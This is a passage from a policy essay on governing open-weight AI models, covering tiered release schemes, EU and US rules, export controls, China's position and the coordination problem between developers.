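Anthropic also developed a less capable version of Mythos for the public (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Releasing a weaker version works better for a closed model, because customers can't retrain it freely. Further training alone made GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, and a state or a well-funded company could similarly retrain any weaker model whose weights were public. Researchers are trying to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out, but Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small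 scale.

### A scheme of tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, combine several of these options. They would let developers publish most models in full. The weights of a model that exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, as UK Biobank does with its genetic and medical records. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that gives no access to the weights. Government AI institutes would help set the thresholds, and developers would have to make an evidence-based case that a release was safe.

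Özcan and colleagues admit that this approach costs money to run, and that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers publish green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can add protection later. That rule is sensible, but they leave the boundaries between zones to a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, its likely users and attackers, and how well society could cope. A developer that wants to publish can easily judge its model green. The zones need boundaries that outsiders can check, and developers need a reason to respect them.

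### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of general-purpose models from writing some technical documentation if they release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and architecture. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Kimi K3's licence sets extra terms for large commercial services, so the model may not qualify for the exemption.

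The relief ends if a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

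K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the computing-power threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits, but it uses 40 billion weights per token and would cross the threshold only after about 42 trillion. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to the danger, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, with an emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't monitor published weights. Anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks also takes on the legal duties of a provider. This helps against a company that sells a modified model, but not against someone who anonymously posts a version with the refusals removed. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but it can't retrieve copies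 that people have already downloaded.

### American policy

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House didn't publish the framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it in August. Developers submit a model for 30 days, during which they limit their own employees' access and keep detailed logs. The framework covers only closed models and explicitly exempts open models after they are released.

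Covering closed models but not open ones is backwards if the purpose is to reduce misuse, since only a closed developer can repair its model after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open models. But a voluntary scheme would still miss most of the leading open models, because it depends on companies wanting to please Washington. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said the scheme was never going to be the right tool for the Chinese models Kimi K3 or Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

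The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, are among the six, so the accord may affect how they decide on a release. But no Chinese developer signed, and a company could meet all three commitments and still publish any weights it liked.

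A Tech Policy Press article argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. American courts might limit such rules. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case they do.

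### Export controls after publication

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has had no legal tool for controlling weights since.

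The US government can restrict access to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while people could get similar abilities elsewhere.

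Nobody could have switched off Kimi K3 in the same way. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because K3 needs dozens of them, but controls don't affect chips people already have or can rent. Governments can also punish the developer. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table" after American officials accused Moonshot of training on the output of American models. Sanctions might slow Moonshot's next model, but they wouldn't remove K3 from anyone's server.

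### China's two aims

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and for making it secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension, and points out that both development and security have long been goals of Chinese law.

China has strong reasons to keep its models open. Cheung and Wang cite the founder of DeepSeek, who told investors that China had about 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve and run Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers design for them. It also builds trust abroad. A Z.ai manager said that American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API, so the company had to open its models to enter that market. Inside China, banks and the military can run an open model offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off.

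Some Chinese scholars want limits on releasing model weights. At a Supreme People's Court meeting in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels: a simple filing for basic models, security assessments and export controls for frontier models, and little or no publication for models that affect national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, this ban would have prevented the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Neither proposal was law by August, but the Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

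Webster thinks Beijing could stop releases whenever it wanted, and may be waiting because American laboratories will probably run into new dangers first. Waiting makes sense for dangers that become obvious early enough to act on. It works less well if developers' monitoring keeps American closed models from doing much harm, because China would then get no warning before its own open models did more harm.

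### The coordination problem

A developer achieves little by withholding a model if a rival publishes an equally capable one. This can lead even public-spirited developers to publish models that they all think should stay closed.

Suppose two developers have equal models. Publishing either one would bring the public $6 million a year in benefits and $10 million in harm. Publishing the second as well would add $1 million in benefits, through competition, and no further harm. The net value to the public, in millions of dollars a year, is:

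| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0 | −4 |
| **A publishes** | −4 | −3 |

If companies A and B care only about the public, each should withhold if the other withholds and publish if the other publishes. The best result is for both to withhold, but each has to trust the other to do so. If each company also earned $5 million from publishing, it would gain by publishing regardless of what the other did. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so a developer who held back last time has less reason to do so again.

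Özcan and colleagues give an example from May 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, and DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. But general benchmarks are a poor measure of whether a model can help make weapons, and in OpenAI's biology tests R1 scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI didn't rate High. So Anthropic's protections may have achieved more than the example suggests.

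A US-only ban on open models would achieve little if Chinese developers kept publishing equally capable ones. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

Few developers would need to agree to a common limit on releases. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from a handful of Chinese companies, so one government could impose the limit on them. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to cover at most a few dozen releases a year, and each side could test whatever the other published. Neither could easily check what the other kept private, but that matters less for an agreement about publication.

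### Rules on models, on access and on harmful acts

Rules on models take effect before anyone is harmed and apply to only a few developers. But regulators have to predict what a model will do, and a mistake either deprives many people of a useful tool or allows a release that can't be undone.

Governments can instead regulate the companies that give people access to models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that these firms are often best placed to deal with misuse. A host that runs GLM-5.3 for customers can check who they are, keep logs and block attacks, though none of the hosts in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment did. Regulating hosts would lower N among people who can't run the model themselves, but it would miss anyone who rents bare machines. Websites that distribute weights also struggle to find harmful versions among so many uploads.

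Social media law also regulates companies, but its task is easier because the European Union can tell a platform to change its ranking algorithm years after launch.

Laws against harmful acts apply whatever tool the offender used, so fraud is illegal whether it is committed with GLM-5.3, Claude or a telephone. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It can therefore help a victim even though nobody can recall Stable Diffusion's published weights. Such laws work best when the police can identify the offender and the damage is limited. They deter foreign intelligence services very little, and a prosecution after a pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm.
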